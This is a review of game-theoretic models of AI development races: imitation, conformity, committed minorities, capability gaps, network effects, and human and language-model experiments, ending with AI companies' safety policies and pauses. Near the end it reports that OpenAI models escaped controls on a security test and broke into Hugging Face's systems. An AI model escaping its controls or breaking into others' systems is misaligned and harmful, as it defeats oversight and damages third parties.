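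This argument fails in larger races, where payoff leads don't change linearly with the mix of safe and unsafe developers. With five developers per race and a disaster risk of 0.96, payoff-based imitation favours safety because safe developers have a large payoff lead when they are common, even though unsafe developers earn more over about 60% of the possible mixes. Under the mixed rule with strong enough selection, unsafe development wins instead. Developers who compare payoffs almost never copy a poorer earner, but those following another rule sometimes do. This limits how much protection a large payoff lead can give, so the range of mixes over which each practice leads matters more than the size of its lead. The effect would be the same if developers copied at random in some reviews.

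### Stable cooperation that cannot spread

The closest published models concern cooperation in general. Molleman and colleagues modelled 30 individuals who could cooperate or defect, with payoff-based learning at least as common as conformist learning. In a social dilemma with only payoff-based learning, cooperation was less likely to take over than under random copying, whatever its initial share. When a quarter or half of learning was conformist, cooperation did well if it started common and badly if it started rare.

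Molleman and colleagues then divided a population of 1,000 into groups, starting with a single cooperator. Cooperation could spread between groups because cooperative groups earned more and individuals occasionally compared themselves with members of other groups. More conformity appeared to help because it left less room for payoff-based learning, which favours defection. When they replaced conformist learning with random copying, cooperation spread even more easily. A lone cooperator entering a group of defectors earns less than they do and is outnumbered. Their conclusion that conformity hinders cooperation is therefore about establishing cooperation, and it is compatible with conformity protecting a convention that already exists.

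They also found that conformity can destroy a stable mixture of two strategies, such as the mixture of CS and AU in the long race at a disaster risk of 0.4. At β = 0.1, payoffs influence copying so little in this race that a κ above 0.02 is enough for a CS convention to repel AU. Above 0.08, an AU convention can also repel CS. At β = 10, the two thresholds rise to about 1.9 and 7.9.

Individuals may also differ in how they learn. In *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014), some players are permanent conformists and the others compare payoffs. When anyone can meet anyone else, defection takes over completely if conformists are in the minority. If they are in the majority, the conformists can settle on either cooperation or defection, while the payoff-driven players defect.

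In a safe industry with a disaster risk of 0.6, this means that a safety norm could partly survive an invasion, with 60% of developers staying safe out of conformity while the other 40% cut corners. The safe developers would earn 0.30 each and the unsafe ones 0.48. If only 40% were conformists, the payoff-driven developers would form an unsafe majority and the conformists would follow them.

### Conformity on networks

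Networks change these results because individuals see only their neighbours. Szolnoki and Perc placed players on a square grid with four neighbours each. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 1 and exploiting a cooperator pays T. Without conformists, defectors took over completely when T exceeded 1.037. With enough conformists, cooperators could dominate up to a T of about 1.5. Conformists smoothed the borders of cooperative clusters, so defectors had more trouble breaking up the clusters, while payoff-driven players allowed the clusters to grow. A population of only conformists did worse because it was equally likely to settle on cooperation or defection.

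Peña and colleagues likewise found that conformity helped cooperation on a ring, but the result was different on *scale-free* networks, where a few hubs have very many neighbours. They simulated 10,000 individuals, half of them cooperators at the start. With payoff-based imitation alone, a successful cooperative hub attracts imitators, whose cooperation raises its earnings further. A defecting hub turns its neighbours into defectors, which lowers its own earnings. Conformity interrupts the spread of cooperation from hubs by making them copy neighbours who earn much less. Scale-free networks with an average of eight neighbours lost most of their advantage over a ring in supporting cooperation once a fifth of imitation was conformist.

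Szolnoki and Perc found that conformity helped on scale-free networks too, but only if they divided each player's payoff by its number of neighbours. The effect was negligible or slightly negative with total payoffs, which Peña and colleagues also used, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

Peña and colleagues found that on scale-free networks, conformity could help cooperation if cooperators began in the majority but clearly harmed it if they began in the minority. Changing the cooperators' initial share from 45% to 55% could reverse the outcome. An invasion analysis begins with nearly everyone safe, so the harm Peña and colleagues found in evenly divided populations doesn't show that conformity would weaken an established safe convention.

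### Conformity in recent work on AI

Nobody appears to have applied conformist imitation to a race between AI developers. The closest recent work concerns AI users and AI agents. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models users who choose between an AI that seeks their approval and one that tries to limit harm to the community. Users copy each other by the same payoff comparison as in the race model, but they also differ in how readily they respond to community sentiment. The harm-limiting AI takes over if its adoption passes a critical level, and otherwise the community drifts back to the approval-seeking one.

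Lewis-Sandy assumes that shared resources run out over time, so the whole community must adopt the harm-limiting AI before then. This is possible only if the community's effective size is small enough, because crossing the barrier takes much longer in a large population. Once everyone has adopted the harm-limiting AI, they stay with it even if its measure of harm proves not to match the community's values. Conformity could lock in an inadequate safety standard in the same way.

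*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses methods from statistical physics to predict when groups of interacting AI agents become misaligned through conformity. It studies how AI systems influence one another, so it parallels the race model but does not estimate how strongly AI companies conform.

### Which rule people follow

Experiments show that some people mainly look at what the majority does, while others mainly look at who succeeds. Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, compared 16 groups of majority-oriented learners with eight groups of success-oriented learners and eight control groups. The majority-oriented groups cooperated considerably more in a social dilemma. Molleman says in *Focusing on the success of others can make us selfish* (2015) that they also tended to earn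 more money as a result.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which rule someone follows. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* describes an experiment in which over 70% of choices matched those of the most successful neighbour. But participants had only two options, so many matches could have happened by chance. Simulations in which everyone copied the best earner never reached the real participants' level of cooperation. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* found a match of about 75%, but the most successful neighbour was almost always a defector, so people who defected for other reasons also seemed to be copying success.

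The same problem arises with AI companies, because if most of them cut corners and prosper, another that does the same could be copying either the successful or the majority. Evidence about copying would be most useful at the start of an invasion, when one company cuts corners and prospers while the rest remain careful, because the two rules then make different predictions.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) tested imitation more directly in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* by varying what people could see. They had 144 participants play 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma on grids of 16. Everyone saw their four neighbours' choices, but only 80 also saw their neighbours' earnings. Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within ten rounds in both conditions, and the distributions of individual cooperation didn't differ significantly between conditions.

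The difference appeared when participants changed their choices. In the paper's regression, a 10-point payoff gap multiplied the odds of switching by 1.9 when participants could see earnings and by 1.3 when they could not. The gap had some effect even without earnings information because it depends partly on choices that participants could see. This supports a payoff comparison like the one in the race model, though Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge that participants may have reacted emotionally to earning less instead of deliberately copying a better strategy.

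In a separate regression, seeing earnings reduced the odds of cooperating by about 28%, which agrees with van den Berg and colleagues' result. But the regression treated every choice as independent, even though the same people made 50 choices each and influenced one another, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

The strongest influence on participants was their own previous choice. Having just cooperated raised the probability of cooperating again by 35 percentage points, while each additional cooperating neighbour raised it by less than three. If this inertia only makes developers review their practices less often, it slows takeovers in both directions without changing their probability. If it is stronger for one practice than for the other, it can favour a convention as biased mutation does.

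These participants were mostly students choosing between two colours for small payments. Grujić and Lenaerts discuss a closer comparison for companies, an experiment by Jose Apesteguia and colleagues in which participants competed in a simulated market. Those participants imitated competitors' successful choices, and did so more when the payoff difference was larger. Other market experiments have found no such imitation.

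### Developers who reason instead of copying

A developer might ignore what rivals earn and choose the practice with the highest payoff for itself, given what the others are doing now. Game theorists call this *myopic best response*. In a very large population, where one developer's switch has almost no effect on average payoffs, it gives the same ESS threshold and invasion barriers as payoff-based imitation.

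In a small industry, the two rules can produce different outcomes. Suppose that one of five developers skips precautions at a disaster risk of 0.75. It earns 0.375, as do its safe rivals, so payoff-based imitation initially favors neither practice, and the unsafe practice takes over with probability 0.39 at the usual selection intensity. A safe developer that reasons about its options would stay safe, because switching would lower its payoff from 0.375 to 0.328, and the unsafe developer would return to precautions to raise its own payoff to 0.5.

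At a disaster risk of 0.70, best response gives less protection. No developer would deliberately start cutting corners, since its payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.45. But if one did so by mistake, each of the others would earn 0.394 by following and only 0.375 by staying safe. If developers review their practices in random order, the lapse spreads to everyone unless the developer who made it reviews first. The chance of a takeover is therefore 0.8, compared with 0.63 under imitation. Best response prevents developers from lowering their own payoffs to get ahead of rivals, but it can also make them more likely than imitators to follow a lapse.

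Developers who look further ahead might not cut corners even at a disaster risk of 0.6. A lone unsafe developer earns 0.6 instead of 0.5 at first, but only 0.3 once everyone has followed. If the others all switch at once, the first developer gains overall only if its lead lasts for more than a fraction 1/q − 1 (here two thirds) of the period it cares about. A company would therefore keep its precautions if it expected rivals to respond quickly, but not if it expected to finish the race before they noticed.

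*Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that perfect reasoning is a less convincing assumption when information is hard to get and people can process only so much of it. Without reliable estimates of disaster risk, even companies that try to reason may look to others for guidance.

Copying can mislead companies when they differ from one another. Fu and Ramazi (2020), in *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, model individuals who copy the highest earner even though the same strategy may earn them less, and give firms competing for market share as an example. Following the majority has a similar drawback. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*, explain that conformity helps a learner when the same behaviour is best for it and for those it learns from, and harms it otherwise. A laboratory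 with little chance of winning a careful race may therefore have good reason to ignore both the majority and the leader.

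## Leaders, laggards and network position

In the 2020 race model every developer has the same speed, so it makes no difference which of them stops taking precautions. In a real industry the unsafe developers might be the strongest companies or the weakest, and they might have many rivals or few. Adding just one faster developer to the model changes who gains by skipping precautions.

### A faster leader

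Suppose that a leader completes λ steps per round when it takes precautions, with λ above 1, and λs when it doesn't. The laggard moves at 1 or s, as before. The table gives the payoffs in a short race, in units of B/W, with the leader's first. (Figures without attribution are again calculations from the 2020 payoffs, with s = 1.5.)

| Leader | Laggard | If λ exceeds s | If s exceeds λ |
|---|---|---|---|
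| safe | safe | λ and 0 | λ and 0 |
| safe | unsafe | λ and 0 | 0 and q |
| unsafe | either | λq and 0 | λq and 0 |

If λ is 2, a laggard that skips precautions still loses. The leader earns about 201 per round and the laggard less than 2, so at β = 0.1 the leader copies the laggard about twice in a billion comparisons.

A laggard may cut corners even when the prize is out of reach. It then has only its market income, which is 0.33 per round with precautions and 1.71(1 − $p_r$) without them, where $p_r$ is the risk of disaster. Skipping precautions therefore earns more whenever $p_r$ is below 0.81. A subsidy that covered the cost of precautions would lower that threshold to 0.22, but it has almost no effect in a short race between equals.

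Laggards also race one another. In an industry of five with one leader at λ = 2, four equal laggards and a disaster risk of 0.70, a laggard that turns unsafe earns 0.34 on average, while the other laggards earn 0.25 and the leader earns 2. The other laggards have a reason to copy it, but all four have a much stronger reason to copy the leader. With β times B/W at 10, there is a 29% chance that all the laggards are unsafe at some point. The lapse lasts about 41 reviews on average, or two years at four reviews per developer per year, and then the whole industry is safe again. With five equal developers, the unsafe practice had a 63% chance of taking over for good.

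This protection exists because the laggards mistakenly attribute the leader's success to its precautions, when it is due to its speed. The same mistake would lead them to copy an unsafe leader. If they compared themselves only with other laggards, unsafe practice would spread to all four with probability 0.66, leaving the leader as the only safe developer.

### When the laggard can win

When λ is 1.2, an unsafe laggard finishes first. A high enough disaster risk deters an equally fast developer from becoming unsafe because it would give up half the prize, but a laggard has no share to give up because it would have lost by staying safe. Even with market income included, being unsafe against a safe leader is better for the laggard at any disaster risk below 0.99.

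The leader then faces a choice between losing and cutting corners too. If both developers reason about their payoffs and choose a practice before the race, no pair of fixed practices is stable at a disaster risk of 0.90. When the leader is safe, the laggard gains by being unsafe, and the leader then gains by being unsafe too. The laggard is then better off being safe, which allows the leader to return to precautions. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, with the leader unsafe 98% of the time and the laggard 86%. A safe norm can therefore collapse at the top of the industry even if no developer imitates another. Equally fast developers, by contrast, could sustain a safe convention at the same risk against an unsafe share of up to 82%.

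A leader has a milder option, which is to skip precautions only for as long as it takes to stay in front. Its average speed has to reach s, so the share of rounds in which it must be unsafe is

$$f=\frac{s-\lambda}{\lambda(s-1)}$$

The last column below assumes that the chance of disaster rises in proportion to the share of unsafe rounds.

| Leader's safe speed λ | Share of rounds the leader must be unsafe | Its chance of disaster when $p_r$ is 0.70 |
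|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | 0% | 0% |
| 1.4 | 14% | 10% |
| 1.3 | 31% | 22% |
| 1.2 | 50% | 35% |
| 1.1 | 73% | 51% |

The leader steadily reduces its precautions as the capability gap narrows, and the gap may narrow even if the laggard breaks no rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a leading and a following AI developer, assumes that the spread of knowledge closes a fixed fraction of the gap every month.

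However, the leader can leave its unsafe rounds until the end. A leader with λ = 1.2 can stay safe for half of the laggard's race, see that the laggard is cutting corners, and still overtake it by doing the same. This is the conditional strategy CS, which fails between equally fast developers because one that falls a step behind never catches up. A faster leader can catch up, so a laggard that expects this response can't win by cutting corners. The leader has to cut corners in advance only if it might not detect the laggard's unsafe behaviour in time.

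### Tests in models of capability gaps

Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem with players who calculate their best choice instead of copying others. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states with fixed capabilities. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its performance is its capability minus its safety. Better performance raises a state's chance of winning, and a parameter called *decisiveness* sets by how much. The winner then uses the technology, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both states, and losing to a rival who avoids disaster is worth 1 − η, where η is the *enmity* between them.

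When decisiveness is so high that the better performer always wins, the safety levels for a capability gap of Δ (up to η) are

$$\text{leader: }\frac{\Delta}{\eta},\qquad \text{laggard: }(1-\eta)\frac{\Delta}{\eta}$$

With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes full precautions. At a gap of 0.45 its safety is 0.5, and at 0.09 it is 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. The laggard's safety is a tenth of the leader's throughout. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and the leader gives up just enough safety to match the laggard's performance. The 2020 race model produces the same pattern through a different mechanism, and here the pattern appears even though a disaster ruins both sides.

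The result weakens as decisiveness falls and luck matters more, because a small sacrifice of safety then adds less to a state's chance of winning, and both states become more careful. Decisiveness also determines whether it helps for rivals to know each other's capabilities. This knowledge makes a race safer when rivals learn they are far apart and more dangerous when they learn they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example with enmity at 0.9, it makes the race more dangerous overall only when decisiveness is above about 6.

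The authors use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The case fits the model, but the authors chose it for that reason, so it is weak evidence about how a laggard in AI would behave.

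Narrowing the gap between leader and laggard can raise or lower the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe analyse states that can deploy a technology at once or wait until they understand its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so a close race is riskier. If they are very hostile and the laggard is capable, it deploys before it understands the risks while it is behind, and the shared risk falls once it draws level. The paper disagrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues because the two models treat catching up differently. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a more capable laggard only puts more pressure on the leader, whereas in *Safety Not Guaranteed* it has also learned how to get the same performance more safely.

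*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they consider a catastrophe bad enough. When the gap is wider, there is a range of perceived severity in which the laggard races but the frontrunner pauses, because it is likely to win even at the slower pace. A leader with λ above s is in a similar position.

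In all four models, the size of the lead matters more than the number of unsafe developers. An invasion barrier of 40% therefore offers little reassurance if the one unsafe developer is close behind the leader.

### Developers who never copy anyone

The fast leader in the industry of five kept its practice because it never saw a better one. Other developers might keep theirs out of conviction, or because an owner or a government insists. Researchers call such players *zealots* or a *committed minority*.

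A lone unsafe mutant usually disappears because it copies a safe rival before anyone copies it. Members of a permanent unsafe group, called zealots, never change strategy, so others can still copy them after each failed invasion. In *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, Nakajima and Masuda (2013) point out that if all the zealots use one strategy and nobody mutates, that strategy is certain to take over, even if there is only one zealot. They therefore calculate the time to takeover instead of the fixation probability. In a population of N ordinary players, this time grows either roughly as N ln N, which is quick, or exponentially with N, which for a large population means practically never.

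The *critical size* of the committed group separates these two cases. To find it for the race model, let z be the share of a very large population that is permanently unsafe, and x the total unsafe share, including the zealots. Safe developers may copy any of the x, but only x − z unsafe developers can ever switch back. With the copying rule from the race model, unsafe practice grows when

$$x\,e^{\beta(f_U-f_S)}>x-z$$

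which rearranges to

$$z>x\left(1-e^{\beta(f_U-f_S)}\right)$$

Below the invasion barrier, unsafe developers earn less than safe ones, so the right-hand side is positive. It is zero when x is zero, rises to a peak, and returns to zero at the barrier. If z is above the peak, nothing stops the spread. When the disaster risk is 0.70 and β × B/W is 10, the peak is 0.02.

| Disaster risk | Unsafe share withstood if its members also copy others | Permanently unsafe share that overturns the safe convention |
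|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 9% |
| 0.80 | 57% | 19% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 38% |

A barrier calculated for ordinary mutants therefore greatly overstates how well a safe convention resists developers that never switch to safety. On the timescale used earlier, with a disaster risk of 0.70 and β = 0.1, a safe industry of 100 developers lasted about 1,800 years against occasional mutants. One permanently unsafe developer shortens that to about 70 years, and three shorten it to about nine. In an industry of five, one permanently unsafe developer converts the other four in less than a year and a half.

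Weaker selection makes the critical group smaller, because developers then copy the zealots more often despite the zealots' lower earnings. At a disaster risk of 0.70, the critical share is 0.2% when β times B/W is 1 and 10% when it is 100. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, report the same tendency in a stag hunt, which is the type of game the race becomes when the disaster risk is between 0.67 and 0.78. Their zealots cooperate in a population of defectors. In their equation for an infinite population, lowering β from 10 to 1 reduces the critical number of zealots from about 40 to about eight per 100 ordinary players.

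That figure of 40 zealots per 100 ordinary players, or 29% of the population, isn't precise. In Cardillo and Masuda's simulations of 10,000 agents, also with β = 10, the population tipped when zealots were about 15% of it. The agents played only about ten randomly drawn games before each comparison of earnings, so chance variation in those earnings may have helped the zealots. The critical size also depends on the updating rule. Under Nakajima and Masuda's reproduction process, it is 21 zealots per 100 ordinary players at full selection strength in a game that simply rewards two players for matching.

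Committed developers can help safety in the same way. At a disaster risk of 0.90, an unsafe industry turns safe on its own once 18% of developers take precautions, but a permanently safe group of 3% is enough to bring about that change. At a disaster risk of 0.60, commitment achieves much less because unsafe developers earn more whatever the mix. A safe convention would survive only if 63% of the industry were unconditionally committed to it. Cardillo and Masuda likewise found no critical mass in a well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma with this copying rule.

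### Why naming experiments carry over only in part

The best-known experimental evidence on committed minorities comes from the *naming game*, in which people try to agree on a name for something. Cardillo and Masuda cite an experiment by Centola and colleagues in which a committed minority could change the group's convention only after reaching a certain size. This supports the general idea that a critical mass exists among real people.

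The naming game's threshold is a poor guide to AI safety. In a naming game, all names work equally well if everybody uses the same one, and two people who choose different names both fail. In a race, the two conventions have different payoffs, and a mismatch gives the whole prize to the unsafe developer. The race most closely resembles a naming game at a disaster risk of about 0.78, where each convention has a barrier of 50%. The calculated critical share is 15% at that risk but only 2% at a risk of 0.70, so a safe margin taken from the naming game could be wrong by a large factor. Participants in a naming game also learn from whether they coordinated, whereas developers in the race model compare earnings.

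### Many rivals or few

Developers can also differ in whom they compete with. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the strategies AS and AU on several networks. A link means that two developers race each other and can copy each other. They compared

- a well-mixed population of 100, in which everybody is linked to everybody;
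- a square grid of 1,024, in which each developer has four neighbours;
- two kinds of scale-free network with 1,000 developers and four links each on average. In one kind, a developer's neighbours are often linked to each other as well.

The short races had the usual prize, market income and cost of precautions, with W = 100 and a 0.5 chance of detection per round. Cimpeanu and colleagues set β to 1 and varied the speed advantage from 1 to 5 and the disaster risk from 0 to 1. They ran each case 25 times, on ten networks of each scale-free type.

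The grid gave almost the same results as the well-mixed population, with slightly more safety near the top of the dilemma zone. On the scale-free networks, unsafe development was much less common across most of the zone, though it remained common at the zone's lower disaster risks. The reduction was greatest in networks where a developer's neighbours were often linked to each other. Hubs were safer than other developers, most clearly at disaster risks of 0.65 and 0.78.

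At a disaster risk of 0.6, an unsafe developer with two safe rivals earns a payoff of 121. A safe neighbour with three links, two of them to safe developers, earns 104 and will copy it. A safe hub with 40 links earns about 1,990 and will not, so an unsafe practice that starts at the edge of the network has trouble reaching the centre. A hub that turns unsafe earns 2,420 at first, but its neighbours copy it. Once they have all done so, its payoff falls to 1,220, well below the 2,040 of a safe hub with safe neighbours.

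This depends on adding up payoffs over all of a developer's races, as if a company with 40 rivals could win 40 prizes. If each payoff is divided by the number of links, the unsafe developer at the edge earns 60 and the hub 50, and the hub has a reason to copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided payoffs this way, nearly all of the improvement disappeared. (The effect of conformity on scale-free networks depended on the same choice.)

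Cimpeanu and colleagues next made some developers permanently safe ("zealots"), starting with the best connected. At a disaster risk of 0.5, unsafe development fell sharply as the hubs became zealots and changed little as more developers followed. There was no sharp fall when the first zealots were developers of middling connectedness. Giving the zealots extra speed or very large subsidies reduced unsafe development only a little further. In a well-mixed population, making 10% of developers permanently safe or unsafe had very little effect on the rest, which Cimpeanu's team attributes to strong selection. With β = 1, the product of β and B/W is 100. At that selection intensity and a disaster risk of 0.6, zealots could protect a safe convention only if practically every developer were one.

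In long races, hubs tended to be unsafe, but placing a single zealot (a permanently safe developer), 0.1% of the population, in the largest hub was usually enough to make everyone safe. This is partly because the simulations have no mutation, so once a zealot is present, an all-safe population is the only state that can last. The hub position adds speed, since the takeover finished within the 10,000 generations of a run.

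These simulations begin with safe and unsafe strategies assigned at random, so they show which practice wins from a mixed start, not whether a few unsafe developers can overturn an established convention. The recommendation to concentrate regulation on the best-connected companies also depends on some companies being much better connected than others. If a handful of leading laboratories all compete with and watch one another, their network is well mixed, and differences in speed matter more than differences in position.

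## Evidence from experiments and from AI companies

The race models' conclusions about whether a safe convention survives depend on how developers respond to rivals and to risk, but these responses are assumed rather than measured. In 2026, researchers had both people and AI models play the race. AI companies' policies and decisions also provide evidence, which is closer to the real case but harder to interpret.

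### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each person played a company racing one anonymous competitor and, after every round, saw both players' choices, earnings, progress and risk. The prize was worth £2. A winner who had been unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group.

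Neither of the experiment's two main preregistered predictions held. People did not play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, did not predict their unsafe choices. From the second round on, the average share of unsafe choices was 64% at a maximum risk of 10% and 56% at both 60% and 90%.

The lack of a difference between the 60% and 90% risks is the result that fits the evolutionary model least well. Under strong selection (β = 2), the model predicts 98% unsafe play at 60% and 2% at 90%. At a maximum risk of 90%, more than half of all choices were unsafe, even though two players who were always safe would have earned about £1.18 each on average, compared with about £0.14 each for two who were always unsafe.

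The higher figure at 10% is weaker evidence than it looks. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after the first results had departed from their model's predictions, and they recruited it from a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two groups. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, maximum risk has no statistically significant effect.

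After the registered tests failed, the researchers looked at how choices depended on the course of the race. In one regression, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 2.4. In the preregistered regression, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout, the factor is only about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). The first regression could overstate the effect, because chance will have paired some people who were both inclined to make unsafe choices, and each would then seem to follow the other. But a pair's general level of unsafe play may also result from how the two reacted to each other, so the preregistered regression could understate the effect.

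The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result is statistically significant only if the regression includes the player's first choice. After a player's own unsafe move, a larger lead goes with slightly more unsafe play. All participants moved at the same speed when they made the same choice, so a player could fall behind only by playing more safely. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how developers behave when they are behind because they are less capable.

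### Reactions within a pair

Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted their four-strategy evolutionary model to the data. They fixed the mutation rate μ at 0.05 and found that a selection intensity β of 0.01 fitted best. At that value, a player who sees a competitor earn 100 more, the entire prize, copies that competitor with probability only 0.73.

Much of the fit comes from this noise, which pulls predicted unsafe play towards 50% at every level of risk, not far from what participants did. One fitted parameter had to match only three group medians, so many other explanations would probably also fit.

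Another, more basic problem with reading β as a measured tendency to imitate is that each participant played only one race, against one person. Participants therefore couldn't see how different strategies fared across a population or carry a strategy from one race to the next. The data show how players reacted to each other within a pair, which is what conditional strategies such as CS and CAS describe.

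A safe player who meets an unsafe one earns less and falls behind, so a safe player who then turns unsafe could be retaliating, trying to catch up or copying a better earner. The experiment also had no safe convention to invade, because people were unsafe more than half the time. To test invasion directly, researchers would have to establish safe practice in a group, introduce one player who cuts corners, and let the others see what that player earns.

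### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. They collected 60 player records from each model and compared them with records from 340 people. The table shows the share of unsafe choices for five of the models, along with the human results and the evolutionary prediction under strong selection.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
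|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models were Claude Sonnet 5, which was unsafe in 22% of its first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5, which was unsafe in 33%. Opus 5 was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its 33% average implies that it was almost never unsafe at 60% either. Of the seven models, Opus 5 came closest to the abrupt switch in the evolutionary model, but it switched at a lower risk than the evolutionary model predicts.

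GPT-5.4-nano has nearly the same averages as people but seems to follow a different rule. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice, the rival's previous move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Matching averages are therefore poor evidence that a language model can stand in for human decision-makers.

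People also varied much more. Pham and colleagues grouped similar records and found 11 common patterns of play. All 11 occurred among the human participants, but every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them. Variety matters because an invasion cannot start within a population whose members all play alike.

Changing a model's instructions could outweigh all other influences on its play. Giving a model the most risk-seeking of six character descriptions, instead of the most cautious, raised its unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured risk preference had almost no relation to unsafe play.

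It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B is also the only model they compared directly with the evolutionary prediction. When the prompt described a technology race, it never chose unsafe development at any level of risk. Pham and colleagues don't treat this result as a refutation of the evolutionary model, because that model predicts which strategies become common after many rounds of copying, while a language model responds to its prompt.

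Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's unsafe choices rose steadily with the number of competitors, as the theory predicts they would, though the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players. Each model played only against copies of itself, so these races could not test whether one unsafe player would convert a safe group.

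### What companies say they will do if a rival cuts corners

A published safety policy can reveal what behaviour in a safe industry can't: whether a developer is unconditionally safe (AS) or would retaliate (CS).

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has included a clause that allows the company to "adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

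The clause is closer to CS than to AS, but the response is slower and milder. OpenAI would wait for a rival's release, investigate, and then relax only some of its requirements, and the clause has no rule for restoring them if the rival becomes safe again. In the race model, a developer that always keeps slightly more protection than an equally capable rival is slightly slower, so it still loses the prize. A leader with a large enough capability advantage could keep the extra protection and still win.

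The framework may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a revision was under way. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI applied the framework to its new Astra model.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unconditional commitment on risk, moving the policy from something like AS (always safe) towards something like CS (conditionally safe). By Anthropic's own account, it made this change before careless rivals had set the pace, whereas a CS developer reacts only to a move that a rival has already made.

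Both policies show that companies have thought about unsafe rivals, but they don't show what the companies would do under pressure. OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival releases and would apply even if the release lost money, so it doesn't describe payoff-based imitation.

### Holding back alone

Companies have also slowed down without waiting for others. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

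These decisions looked like AS while they lasted, but CS would have looked the same unless rivals were neglecting safety at the time. A temporary pause also can't show what a company would do if it were about to lose its lead.

OpenAI's pause might fit neither strategy. It came two months after OpenAI's models, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, escaped the controls on a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A developer that becomes more careful after its own accident is responding to new information about risk, but strategies in the race models respond only to rivals, and the disaster risk in those models never changes.

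OpenAI argues that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground, and proposes that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing agreed capability limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal resembles the model of voluntary commitments, in which signatories act safely only towards each other. The Information expects that getting every frontier developer to agree will be hard (*OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*).

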